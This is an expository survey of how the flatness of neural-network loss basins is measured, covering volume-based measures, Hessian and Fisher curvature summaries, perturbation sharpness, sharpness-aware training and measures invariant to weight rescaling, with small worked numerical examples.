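# Measures of loss-basin flatness around trained neural network parameters

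## What it means for a trained network to lie in a flat basin

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training changes these numbers step by step until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Usually, a great many settings near the final one fit the examples almost equally well, and the region they fill is called a basin. A basin is flat if the parameters can move a long way before the fit gets noticeably worse, and sharp if a small movement is enough to worsen it noticeably. Researchers have tried to measure flatness since the 1990s, and their measures do not always rank two networks the same way.

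### Parameters, loss and the loss landscape

The loss is a single number that measures how badly a network does its task. A language model, for instance, predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text. Its loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. This loss is about 0.7 if the probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred.

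The training loss is the average of this number over the training examples, and the population loss is its average over everything the same source of data could produce. Developers can compute the training loss exactly, but they can only estimate the population loss, from data kept out of training. The gap between them can be large. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, cites a well-known demonstration that large networks reach zero error on their training data even when the labels are pure noise, which contains nothing that would carry over to new examples.

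The loss landscape is the population loss L(w) as a function of w, the full list of parameters, with the data held fixed. With two parameters, it is an ordinary surface whose height above a plane is the loss. A large network has billions of horizontal axes instead of two, but the terms "valley" and "wall" are still used. A local minimum is a setting w₀ with no lower-loss setting in its immediate neighbourhood. The theory of basins concerns local minima of the population loss. In practice, researchers use the setting where training stopped in place of w₀ and the training loss in place of L, and both are approximations.

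### The volume of low-loss parameters

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) define a basin's size exactly in *The Local Learning Coefficient*. Their definition uses a ball around w₀ small enough that no point in it has a lower loss than w₀. For a tolerance ε > 0, the basin's size is V(ε), the volume of the part of the ball where L(w) − L(w₀) < ε. With one parameter this "volume" is a length, and with two it is an area.

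One can ask how steep the basin's walls are, which is a matter of curvature. One can ask how large V is at some chosen ε. Or one can ask how fast V shrinks as ε falls towards zero; the exponent of that shrinkage is the learning coefficient, the central quantity of a branch of statistics called singular learning theory. People use the word "flat" for all of these, and a network with a single weight is enough to show that the answers can conflict. Compare a loss of w² with a loss of 10,000w⁴, both with their minimum at w = 0:

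| Tolerance ε | Width of the basin for w² | Width of the basin for 10,000w⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.063 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.00000001 | 0.0002 | 0.002 |

The second loss is flatter by curvature, since its second derivative at the minimum is zero. It is sharper by volume at ε = 0.01, where its basin is about a third as wide as the first. It is flatter by rate of shrinkage, because when ε falls by a factor of 16, its basin becomes only two times narrower while the first becomes four times narrower. Anyone who reports that a network is flat therefore has to say which measure they used and, for volume, the value of ε.

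If the loss rises as a parabola in each of d independent directions, then V(ε) is approximately c·ε^(d/2), where the constant c depends on the curvatures. The exponent d/2 is the same for every such minimum of a given network, so V(ε) differs between these minima only through c. Lau and colleagues stress that neural networks do not behave this way, because many changes to their parameters leave the function they compute unchanged.

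A standard example has two weights, a and b, that multiply an input one after the other, when the correct output is always zero. The loss is then proportional to a²b². It is zero when either weight is zero, so the lowest points form a cross rather than a single point. On the square where a and b run from −1 to 1, Levine finds that the area where a²b² is below a small tolerance ε is of order √ε·log(1/ε). For ε = 0.0001, this area is about 0.22. The round bowl a² + b² also has two parameters, but its area at the same tolerance is about 0.0003, roughly 700 times smaller.

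### Why a wide basin takes fewer bits to describe

The link between flatness and simplicity goes back to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*. They defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of parameter settings where the error stays small and the network computes almost the same function. This is stricter than V(ε), which also counts settings that reach a similar loss by computing a different function. They argued for seeking such regions using the minimum description length principle, which Hinton and van Camp (1993) had already applied to neural networks in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*. Under this principle, the best model of some data is the one that minimizes the bits needed to describe the model plus the bits needed to describe the data's departures from it.

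A sender who has a trained network could convey the correct outputs to a receiver who has only the inputs by transmitting the weights, and then corrections wherever the network is wrong. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber use a simple code to determine how many binary digits each weight needs. The sender starts with the interval of values that the weight could take, halves it, and writes a 1 or a 0 to record which half contains the weight. The sender repeats this until the remaining interval lies wholly inside the range in which the weight can vary without significantly affecting the network's performance.

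Suppose a weight can lie between 0 and 1, and any value between 0.25 and 0.5 gives practically the same network. Halving the range twice, first to 0–0.5 and then to 0.25–0.5, isolates these values, so encoding the weight takes 2 bits. If the tolerated values fill only 1/1024 of the range, encoding the weight takes ten halvings, or 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1024. (If the tolerated interval does not line up with the halvings, the code needs at most one more bit.) A million weights of each sort take 2 million and 10 million bits. If both networks fit the data equally well, their corrections are equally long, so the network in the wider basin has the shorter total description.

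Lau and colleagues calculate the number of bits needed to specify all the weights together as −log₂ of the fraction of the ball that V(ε) fills. A region that fills a quarter of the ball takes 2 bits, and one that fills 1/1024 of it takes 10. They point out that this number is weak as a measure because it depends on ε, and the definition doesn't specify which ε to use.

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) shows that the description-length argument can also be used to choose the tolerance ε. With a larger ε, the weights take fewer bits to send, but the receiver gets a worse model and needs slightly more bits to correct each data point. For n data points, the best compromise is an ε proportional to 1/n, since a finer tolerance would separate models that n points are too few to tell apart. As n grows, ε therefore shrinks, and the growth of the description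 depends on how fast V shrinks with it. This is a reason to consider that rate as well as the size of a basin at one tolerance.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber thought that networks with shorter descriptions would predict new data better, and tested this by training networks with an added penalty that favours wide basins. In one experiment the networks had to classify 200 noisy points, where the noise makes an error rate of at least 9.27 per cent unavoidable. On 120,000 fresh points, ten ordinarily trained networks had error rates between 1.10 and 1.37 percentage points above that limit. Ten networks with the same starting weights and the flatness penalty came within 0.25 points of it. The result is encouraging, but the problem is small, and the penalty also switched off all but one of the hidden units, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of flatness from that of a smaller network.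 The step from short descriptions to good predictions rests on the minimum description length principle, which is not a theorem about networks trained by gradient descent.

### What people want from a measure of flatness

The oldest motive for measuring flatness is to predict how well a network will perform on new data. The training loss cannot predict this, since networks can fit noise. The number of parameters cannot either. Levine cites a proof that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labelling of n points in d dimensions. A property of the basin might be a better predictor.

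A second motive is to compare solutions that have the same loss. Urdshals and colleagues describe how a network can reach a given loss either by memorising the training data, which uses a relatively large share of its weights, or by finding a general rule, which uses few. The resulting networks may behave very differently on unfamiliar inputs. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, with various learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum (settings that control the steps of training). Most runs ended with a training loss near zero, but the estimated learning coefficient still differed between runs, and the runs with lower estimates tended to classify new images more accurately.

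The most recent reason to measure flatness is to find structure inside a network. By varying only some of the parameters, one can measure the flatness of the part of the network they make up. With a suitable change to the loss, one can also try to measure the flatness associated with a single thing the network represents. Both methods require some knowledge of what is inside the network.

### The parts of a transformer

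Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, describes the design as a shared channel that each part reads from and adds to. This channel, called the residual stream, has one vector for each token position. At any depth, that vector equals the starting vector plus everything earlier parts have added.

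Each layer of a standard transformer adds to the residual stream twice, first through its attention heads and then through its MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Each head uses its own four weight matrices to compute how much each position should draw on the others and to copy information between positions accordingly. The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, usually producing a vector with many more dimensions, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by another matrix to return to the original size. The entries of the intermediate vector are the MLP's neurons. Restricting a measure of flatness to one head or one MLP means varying only that component's matrices.

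### Activation space and its features

Activations are the numbers that a network computes on its way from input to output, such as the residual stream at a certain layer and position. They change with every input, whereas the parameters stay fixed after training. A point in parameter space is an entire network, while a point in activation space is the internal state of one part of one network on one input. Parameter space also has far more dimensions. For a residual stream of 1,000 numbers and an MLP with 4,000 neurons, the MLP's output is a point in a 1,000-dimensional space, while its two matrices span 8 million dimensions of parameter space.

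Basins lie in parameter space, while features are quantities that the network computes and represents in its activations, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. Researchers usually look for features as directions in activation space, taking a feature to be more strongly present the further an activation vector extends along its direction. Barez and colleagues treat this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and list cases it does not fit.

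Individual neurons would be more convenient units, but they often respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A likely explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. Levine illustrates it with five directions in a plane, 72 degrees apart. When two neighbouring features are both present at strength 1, a reading along either direction gives 1.31 instead of 1. This error of 0.31 is tolerable if few features are active at once.

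A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to recover these directions. It rewrites each activation vector x as

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

where b is a fixed vector, each d is a learned direction of length one, and each f is the strength of that feature on the input in question. Training penalises the error of the reconstruction and also the sum of the strengths, which pushes most strengths to exactly zero. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from an MLP with 512 neurons. Their SAEs learned between 512 and 131,072 directions, and the one they examined most closely had 4,096.

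Bricken and colleagues leave open whether the network itself uses the learned directions as units or whether they are only a convenient way to describe its activations. Levine raises the same question. It can be tested because SAE training uses only the activations and ignores how the directions affect the network's later computation. Evidence about those effects, or about the parameters, can therefore serve as an independent check. A natural control is to run the same test on random directions.

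The most common check of this kind is ablation. A researcher replaces the output of a component, or the strength of a feature, with zero or with its average over many inputs, runs the rest of the computation as usual, and records how the predictions change. Using the average keeps the component's typical contribution and removes only what depends on the particular input. If the behaviour under study disappears, the component was necessary for it. Ablation makes one large change to the activations and leaves the parameters alone, while a measure of flatness concerns small changes to the parameters, so the two may rank the parts of a network differently.

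## Measuring flatness by curvature and by perturbation

Many measures of flatness approximate the loss near a minimum by a quadratic function, a bowl whose shape depends only on the loss's second derivatives. Some researchers compute its shape from those derivatives, while others move the parameters and record how much the loss rises. The two approaches give nearly the same information for small movements, but they can disagree when the movements are larger or the basin isn't quadratic.

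### The quadratic approximation

For a small displacement u from the minimum w₀, Taylor's theorem gives

L(w₀ + u) ≈ L(w₀) + g·u + ½ uᵀHu

Here g is the gradient, the vector of first derivatives of the loss, and H is the Hessian. For a network with d parameters, H is a d × d matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the second derivative of the loss with respect to parameters i and j. At a minimum g is zero, because otherwise a small step against the gradient would lower the loss, so only the last term contributes to the rise.

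H is symmetric, so it has d mutually perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, along which the loss curves independently. If a displacement moves a distance a₁ along the first eigenvector, a₂ along the second and so on, the loss rises by approximately

½(h₁a₁² + h₂a₂² + … + h_d·a_d²)

where h₁ ≥ h₂ ≥ … ≥ h_d are the eigenvalues, or curvatures. None of them can be negative at a minimum.

If all of them are positive, the region where the loss rises by less than ε is an ellipsoid. It extends √(2ε/hᵢ) from the minimum along eigenvector i, and its volume is

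V(ε) ≈ c_d · (2ε)^(d/2) / √(h₁h₂…h_d)

where c_d is the volume of a d-dimensional ball of radius one. The product under the root is the determinant of H, and it is what makes the constant in V(ε) differ from one such minimum to another.

### Four ways to summarise the curvatures

The largest eigenvalue, h₁, is the curvature in the steepest direction. It also limits how fast a network can train. In the quadratic approximation, a gradient descent step with learning rate η multiplies the displacement in the steepest direction by 1 − ηh₁, so the displacement grows once η exceeds 2/h₁.

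The trace of H is the sum of its eigenvalues, which equals the sum of its diagonal entries. Divided by d, it is the average curvature over random directions. It is a sensible measure only near a minimum, because elsewhere some eigenvalues can be negative and cancel positive ones. For this reason, *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) limits the use of the trace as an indicator of sharpness to Hessians whose eigenvalues are all positive.

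The log-determinant is the sum of the logarithms of the eigenvalues. It measures volume, because the logarithm of V(ε) goes down by 1 when the log-determinant goes up by 2. A single zero eigenvalue makes the log-determinant minus infinity. *Improving Convergence and Generalization Using Parameter Symmetries* (2023) describes a variant that adds up only the logarithms of the k largest eigenvalues.

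The same paper also defines sharpness as the number of eigenvalues above a cutoff. This is the number of directions in which the basin is narrower than a chosen width, regardless of how much narrower.

These summaries can rank two basins in every possible order, even with only two parameters:

| | Elongated basin (eigenvalues 100 and 0.01) | Round basin (eigenvalues 1 and 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | 100 | 1 |
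| Trace | 100.01 | 2 |
| Log-determinant | 0 | 0 |
| Eigenvalues above 0.1 | 1 | 2 |
| Extent along each eigenvector at ε = 0.01 | 0.014 and 1.4 | 0.14 and 0.14 |
| Area at ε = 0.01 | 0.063 | 0.063 |

The elongated basin is much sharper by the largest eigenvalue and the trace, and flatter by the count. By volume there is nothing to choose between them, since the elongated basin is ten times narrower in one direction and ten times wider in the other. (The equality assumes that the quadratic approximation still holds 1.4 units from the minimum, which is less likely than that it holds 0.14 units away.)

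*How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) uses "sharpness" for the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian and "wide basin" for a basin where the loss rises slowly in most directions. Under these definitions, a minimum with one eigenvalue of 100 and a million tiny ones is both sharp and wide.

Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, argue that neither the largest eigenvalue nor the trace reflects the whole spectrum. They divide the eigenvalues by their sum and measure how uneven the resulting shares are. The elongated basin is again sharper by this measure. But multiplying every eigenvalue by 100 makes a basin ten times narrower in every direction without changing the shares, so the measure describes a basin's shape but not its size.

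### Computing curvature without forming the Hessian

A network with a million weights has a Hessian H with a trillion entries, and finding all its eigenvalues exactly would take a number of operations proportional to the cube of the number of weights. The usual algorithms instead multiply H by vectors, since a computer can calculate the product Hv quickly for any vector v without building the matrix.

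*PyHessian* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2019), which presents a software library for Hessian computations, describes how to compute Hv, the product of the Hessian H and a vector v. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing derivatives in a network, first gives the gradient g. The program then takes the dot product of g and v and differentiates the resulting number with respect to the weights. Because v is fixed, the result is exactly Hv. The extra differentiation takes about as much computation as one gradient.

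**Power iteration** finds the eigenvalue of H with the largest absolute value. At a minimum this is the largest eigenvalue, but elsewhere it could be negative. The method starts from a random vector, multiplies it by H, rescales the result to length one, and repeats. Each multiplication scales the vector's component along each eigenvector by the corresponding eigenvalue, so the vector gradually aligns with the eigenvector whose eigenvalue is largest in absolute value. If the two largest eigenvalues are 100 and 50, the component along the first eigenvector grows by a factor of about 1,000 relative to the second in ten multiplications. If they are 100 and 99, the same relative growth takes almost 700 multiplications.

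**Hutchinson's method** estimates the trace of H by averaging vᵀHv over many vectors v whose entries are +1 or −1 at random. In vᵀHv, each diagonal entry of H is multiplied by (±1)² = 1, and each off-diagonal entry is multiplied by a product of two independent signs, which is zero on average. The off-diagonal entries therefore cause all the error in a single draw, and their contribution shrinks toward zero as more draws are averaged. For a 2 × 2 matrix with 2 and 3 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere, the vector (1, 1) gives 7 and the vector (1, −1) gives 3. Their average is 5, the correct trace. *Flatness-Aware Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, a 2025 paper on a training method, used 100 such vectors for a ResNet-34 image classifier.

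**Stochastic Lanczos quadrature** estimates how the whole spectrum is distributed:

1. Draw a random vector and scale it to length one.
2. Multiply it by H repeatedly, each time removing whatever part of the result lies along the earlier vectors. After q steps, this Lanczos procedure yields q perpendicular directions and a small q × q matrix T that describes how H acts within them.
3. Compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of T exactly. Each eigenvalue of T marks a position in the spectrum of H, and the square of the first entry of its eigenvector is the share of the spectrum to place there.
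4. Spread each share into a narrow Gaussian bump around its position.
5. Repeat with new random vectors and average the curves.

The method works because a random vector's squared length is, on average, split equally among the eigenvectors of H, so every eigenvalue gets equal weight. The output is a smooth curve built from q points per run, so it shows roughly what fraction of the eigenvalues lies in each range rather than listing them individually.

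Yao and colleagues used all three computations to test whether batch normalization, a layer that standardises activations during training, makes the loss landscape smoother, as many researchers thought. In a 32-layer image classifier, removing batch normalization raised the trace from about 2,000 to about 10,000. But in a 20-layer version, removing it lowered the trace and cut the largest eigenvalue from about 150 to about 100, while accuracy fell from 92 to 87 per cent.

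Curvature is also hard to measure in language models. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) point out that fast attention routines usually lack second derivatives, and that searches for the largest eigenvalue can take hundreds of steps and still fail to converge. They say most earlier studies stopped at around 10 million parameters. They instead find the smallest step size η that would raise the loss in the direction of the next training update, and call 2/η the critical sharpness. To find η, they double or halve the step until they have bracketed the threshold, then bisect. This usually takes only five or six evaluations of the loss. They applied the method to OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters.

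For plain gradient descent in a quadratic bowl, critical sharpness is an average of the eigenvalues, weighted by the share of the squared gradient that lies along each eigenvector. It therefore never exceeds h₁, and equals h₁ only if the gradient points along the steepest direction. When Kalra and colleagues trained small networks on the full dataset at every step, h₁ climbed steadily from early on, while critical sharpness stayed nearly constant and then jumped. Critical sharpness also requires an update direction, and gradient descent has none at an exact minimum, so the measure is better suited to following a training run than to describing the basin where the run ends.

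### When the Fisher matrix can stand in for the Hessian

Many studies use the Fisher information matrix in place of the Hessian. To compute it, one takes an input, draws an output from the network's predicted probabilities, and computes the gradient of that output's log-probability. The products of all pairs of entries in this gradient form a d × d matrix. The Fisher matrix F is the average of these matrices over draws and inputs, so it never has negative eigenvalues. A small displacement u changes the predictions by about ½ uᵀFu in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

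Its connection with the Hessian is easiest to see for a network with one weight, one output f(w) and the squared-error loss ½(f − y)². Differentiating twice gives

(f′)² + (f − y)·f″

The product of first derivatives, (f′)², is the Fisher information if we read squared error as the negative log-probability of Gaussian noise with variance one. The remaining term multiplies the network's error by the curvature of its output. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) explains that the same split holds for a large class of losses, including the cross-entropy loss used by language models. Under the paper's conditions, the Fisher matrix is exactly the part of the Hessian that leaves out the curvature of the network's outputs.

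The Fisher matrix approximates the Hessian well when the neglected term is small. This happens when the network fits every data point closely, and Kunstner and colleagues give a bound on the difference that goes to zero as the errors do. A language model can't meet this condition because text is never that predictable. But Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal note in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) that the Fisher matrix also approaches the Hessian under a weaker condition, when the model's predicted probabilities approach the true ones. Individual errors remain, but they average to zero for each input. The approximation is therefore reasonable for a trained language model, and it improves as the predicted probabilities become more accurate.

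A third matrix, the "empirical Fisher", uses the gradients for the outputs in the dataset instead of outputs drawn from the model. Researchers have used it to measure curvature, but Kunstner and colleagues warn that it doesn't generally capture it. For example, suppose the model f = wx is trained with squared error, and its prediction is off by 0.1 for a data point with x = 2. The Hessian and the Fisher information are both x² = 4, but the empirical Fisher is the squared gradient, (0.1 × 2)² = 0.04. With a perfect fit it would be zero, although the curvature would still be 4. An experimenter who used it would therefore conclude that better-fitted networks are flatter even if their curvature had not changed. The names are also confusing, because researchers sometimes call the empirical Fisher simply the Fisher, and some statisticians use "empirical Fisher" for the matrix that Kunstner and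 colleagues call the Fisher.

### Worst-case and average-case sharpness

One can also measure sharpness without any second derivatives, by moving the weights and evaluating the loss again. Worst-case sharpness is the largest rise in loss anywhere within a distance ρ of the trained setting:

max over |u| ≤ ρ of L(w₀ + u) − L(w₀)

Average-case sharpness is the mean rise when each weight receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation ρ.

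In the quadratic approximation, the worst-case measure depends on the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, h₁, and the average-case measure depends on its trace. In the worst case, the displacement must satisfy a₁² + … + a_d² ≤ ρ². It raises the loss most when it has length ρ and lies entirely along the eigenvector with eigenvalue h₁, which gives a rise of ½ρ²h₁. In the average case, the noise has mean square ρ² along every eigenvector, so the expected rise is ½ρ²(h₁ + … + h_d), or ½ρ² times the trace.

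With ρ = 0.1, the elongated basin has a worst-case sharpness of 0.5 and an average-case sharpness of 0.50005, and the round basin has 0.005 and 0.01. The averages exceed the worst cases because ρ limits the total distance moved in the worst-case definition but sets the size of the noise on each weight in the average-case one. Noise of size ρ on each of d weights moves the network a total distance of about ρ√d. For a million weights and ρ = 0.05, that is 50 units, a thousand times the radius of the worst-case search. *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* (Wen, Ma and Li, 2022) avoids the mismatch by scaling each random displacement to length ρ, which makes the average rise ρ²/(2d) times the trace.

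Worst-case sharpness is best known from the training method that Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*. The method trains a network to lower the highest loss within distance ρ of the current weights, instead of only the loss at those weights. Finding the highest point exactly would take too much computation, so at each step the algorithm moves a distance ρ up the gradient, computes a new gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. This takes two gradient computations per step instead of one. They found ρ = 0.05 to be a solid default.

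Wen and colleagues prove that, with this shortcut, the method reduces the largest eigenvalue if each step uses all the data and the trace if each step uses a single example. The proof applies to small ρ and small learning rates, and assumes that the minima form a smooth surface. Exactly minimizing the loss one step up the gradient would instead favour minima whose smallest non-zero eigenvalue is low. Near a minimum, the gradient can point along any curved direction, depending on which side of the minimum the weights are, and exact minimization would settle where it points along the least curved one.

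Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) measure the worst-case sharpness of a trained network in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*. They search for the highest loss by taking repeated uphill steps, and find that about 20 steps are usually enough. Any such search can miss the true maximum, so its result is a lower bound. Estimating average-case sharpness only requires evaluating the loss, and the error comes from using a limited number of noise samples.

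Andriushchenko and colleagues also show that the two measures behave differently if training has stopped short of a minimum. The gradient term g·u averages to zero under symmetric noise, but it adds about ρ|g| to the worst-case measure. Suppose the gradient has length 0.01 and h₁ is 10. At ρ = 0.05, the curvature term is 0.0125 and the gradient term is only 0.0005. At ρ = 0.001, the curvature term is 0.000005 and the gradient term is twice as large, so the worst-case measure mostly reflects unfinished training.

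The average-case measure has the same problem if it uses absolute differences in loss. A fall in loss on one side then no longer offsets a rise on the other, so any remaining gradient contributes to the result. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) uses this version, averaging over 100 perturbed copies of a network.

Choosing the perturbation size ρ is harder than avoiding a leftover gradient. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the trace and the largest eigenvalue with versions computed from perturbations of finite size. They scaled the perturbations to the size of each weight because rescaling weights can change curvature without changing the network's function. The choice of ρ usually mattered much more for explaining generalization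 than the choice between trace and largest eigenvalue. In an exactly quadratic bowl, dividing the perturbation-based measures by ρ² would remove their dependence on ρ.

### Where the quadratic approximation fails

Even with only one weight, curvature can fail to measure flatness. At w = 0, it distinguishes w² from w⁴, but it can't distinguish w⁴ from a constant loss. The second derivative is zero for both w⁴ and the constant, even though w⁴ rises on either side of w = 0.

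A perturbation of finite size can. For one weight, the finite-scale version of the largest eigenvalue that Cheng and colleagues use, leaving out their scaling by the size of the weight, is

[L(σ) + L(−σ) − 2L(0)] / σ²

For w² this is 2 at every σ, and for the constant loss it is always 0. For w⁴ it is 2σ², so w⁴ looks as sharp as w² at σ = 1 but almost flat at σ = 0.1, where the value is only 0.02. Identifying the kind of minimum therefore requires seeing how the result changes with σ.

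The same thing happens in the two-weight network whose loss is proportional to a²b². At the origin, where its two lines of minima cross, every second derivative is zero, so the Hessian is flat in both directions, although the loss rises along every diagonal. The Fisher matrix is also zero there, because the network's output is proportional to ab, whose first derivatives, b and a, are both zero at the origin.

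Wen and colleagues state that when minima form a smooth surface, the number of non-zero eigenvalues plus the dimension of the surface is at most the number of parameters. The number of zero eigenvalues is therefore an upper limit on the number of directions in which the parameters can move without changing the loss. For w⁴, the limit is 1, but the true number is 0.

This also makes the count unreliable for its most natural use, which is estimating how fast the basin's volume shrinks with ε. If the loss curved quadratically in r directions and were exactly constant in all the others, the volume of the basin within a fixed ball would shrink as ε^(r/2), so the count of non-zero eigenvalues, r, would give the rate. For w⁴ the count is 0, which implies no shrinkage, but the width of the basin is 2ε^(1/4), which does shrink with ε.

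Some evidence suggests that the loss around real networks' minima also departs from a quadratic bowl. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Jules and colleagues, who let the weights of trained networks wander around their minima at different "temperatures", or strengths of random motion. At any one temperature, the fluctuations in loss looked like those in a quadratic bowl. But at higher temperatures, the weights reached regions with systematically larger curvature, whereas a quadratic bowl has the same curvature everywhere.

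### Why counting flat directions needs a cutoff

Even where the quadratic approximation is good, an experimenter can't simply count the zero eigenvalues, because rounding errors and incomplete training turn them into small numbers, some of them negative. Zhang and colleagues replace the negative ones with their absolute values, which is harmless for their purpose but doesn't show which of the small eigenvalues should be zero.

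A cutoff would solve the problem if the spectrum had a clear gap. If every eigenvalue were either above 1 or below 10⁻⁶, any cutoff between the two would give the same count. But if a million eigenvalues were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10⁻⁸ to 10², a cutoff of 10⁻³ would give 500,000 curved directions and a cutoff of 10⁻⁵ would give 700,000, and there would be no reason in the spectrum to prefer either number.

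Stochastic Lanczos quadrature can't distinguish zero eigenvalues from very small ones, because it blurs each eigenvalue into a bump of some chosen width. Eigenvalues much smaller than that width merge into a single peak at zero. Narrowing the bumps does not help once the q quadrature points are too few to resolve that part of the spectrum.

The eigenvalue cutoff can be set from a tolerated rise in loss, ε, and a distance, R. Moving a distance R along an eigenvector with eigenvalue h raises the loss by ½hR², so a cutoff of 2ε/R² counts the directions in which the loss rises by more than ε within distance R. For ε = 0.01 and R = 1, the cutoff is 0.02. The experimenter still has to choose ε and R, and the count assumes that the loss is quadratic out to R.

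## How rescaling the weights changes curvature, and which measures it leaves alone

Two networks that compute the same function can have very different curvatures. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) made this point in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets*, and many later measures of sharpness are attempts to avoid this problem.

### One function, two curvatures

A network with two weights, f(x) = abx, shows that rescaling weights can change the curvature of the loss without changing the function the network computes. Suppose the correct output for x = 1 is 1, so the loss is (ab − 1)². Every pair of weights with ab = 1 is a minimum and computes the same function, f(x) = x. The Hessian at such a minimum has 2b² and 2a² on its diagonal and 2 off the diagonal, so its trace is 2(a² + b²). The trace is 4 at (1, 1) and 200.02 at (10, 0.1). One eigenvalue is zero at both points, because the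 loss stays at zero along the curve ab = 1, so the trace equals the largest eigenvalue.

Perturbing the weights also shows that the loss is more sensitive at (10, 0.1) than at (1, 1). Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 on each weight raises the expected loss by 1.00 at (10, 0.1) but by only 0.02 at (1, 1). The valley is also narrower at (10, 0.1). For a loss tolerance of 0.01, it extends about 0.01 to either side of the curve there, compared with about 0.07 at (1, 1). Yet both networks give the same output for every input, so they make the same errors on new data.

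The example carries over to networks with ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Multiplying a ReLU unit's input by a positive number c multiplies its output by c. Multiplying one layer's weights and any biases by c and dividing the next layer's weights by c therefore leaves what the network computes unchanged. This divides the curvatures of the first layer by c² and multiplies those of the second by c². If each layer contributes 10 to the trace, c = 10 raises the total from 20 to 0.1 + 1,000 = 1,000.1. Many transformers use GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU, for which Zhang and colleagues note that the rescaling holds only approximately.

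### What the argument refutes and what it leaves open

Rescaling the weights changes the curvature without changing the function the network computes. In the example, it multiplies the curvature by 50 and leaves the error on new data the same. Curvature therefore can't be what determines whether a network generalizes, and a difference in trace between two networks may reflect only the sizes of their weights.

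Training may never reach the sharp copies that rescaling produces. In the two-weight network, gradient descent with very small steps keeps a² − b² constant, so a run that starts at (0.5, 0.4) ends near (1.02, 0.98), where the trace is 4.004. To end at (10, 0.1), it would have to start with a² − b² at about 100. Gradient descent can settle at (10, 0.1) only if the learning rate is below 2/200.02, or about 0.01. Weight decay, a penalty on the sum of squared weights, also favours (1, 1) over (10, 0.1).

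Curvature could therefore still correlate with generalization among the solutions that training reaches. This has to be tested by experiment, and the result could differ between training procedures.

### Measures built to survive rescaling

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021) proposed adaptive sharpness, which is worst-case sharpness with each movement measured relative to the size of the weight. In its common form it is

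max of L(w + u) − L(w) over all u with Σ(uᵢ/wᵢ)² ≤ ρ²

If a and b change by fractions s and t, the loss in the two-weight network becomes ((1 + s)(1 + t) − 1)², which does not depend on a or b. For ρ = 0.1, the maximum loss around every minimum on the curve is therefore 0.021. The same cancellation occurs for any rescaling of individual weights that preserves the function.

Relative flatness, from Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2021), applies to the weight matrix of one layer, usually the last. If its rows are w₁, w₂ and so on, the measure is

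κ = Σ (w_s · w_s′) × trace(H_s,s′), summed over all pairs of rows

where H_s,s′ contains the second derivatives with respect to rows s and s′. Despite the name, a high value means a sharp minimum. Multiplying the layer by c multiplies the dot products by c² and divides the second derivatives by c², so κ stays the same. For the weight b in the example, it is b² × 2a² = 2 all along the curve.

The reason to multiply curvature by the weights is more than bookkeeping. Let h be the features a layer receives and W its weight matrix. Then, for any matrix A,

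W(h + ρAh) = (W + ρWA)h

so shifting the features in proportion to their size has the same effect as shifting the weights in proportion to theirs. A network that tolerates proportional changes to its weights also tolerates small changes to its features. This helps on new data if new examples look like slightly altered training examples and have the same labels.

Some rescalings still change relative flatness. Suppose the last layer has weights (1, 1) and receives features (1, 1), with a squared-error loss. Then κ, the squared weight norm times the trace of the Hessian, is 2 × 4 = 8. Multiplying the first feature by 10 and its outgoing weight by 0.1 leaves the output unchanged, but κ becomes 1.01 × 202, or about 204. In a ReLU network, rescaling a single neuron can produce this change.

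The Fisher-Rao norm of Liang, Poggio and colleagues (2019) uses the Fisher matrix F instead of the Hessian. It is √(wᵀFw), which is 2 everywhere on the curve ab = 1 if the noise in the output has variance one. For a ReLU network without biases, the norm depends only on the number of layers, the network's outputs and the derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs, so two such networks of equal depth that compute the same function have the same norm. This makes the norm fully invariant within this class, but also more a property of the function than of the region around the weights. In practice, researchers compute it from the dataset's labels, so it falls towards zero as the fit becomes perfect, as the empirical Fisher does.

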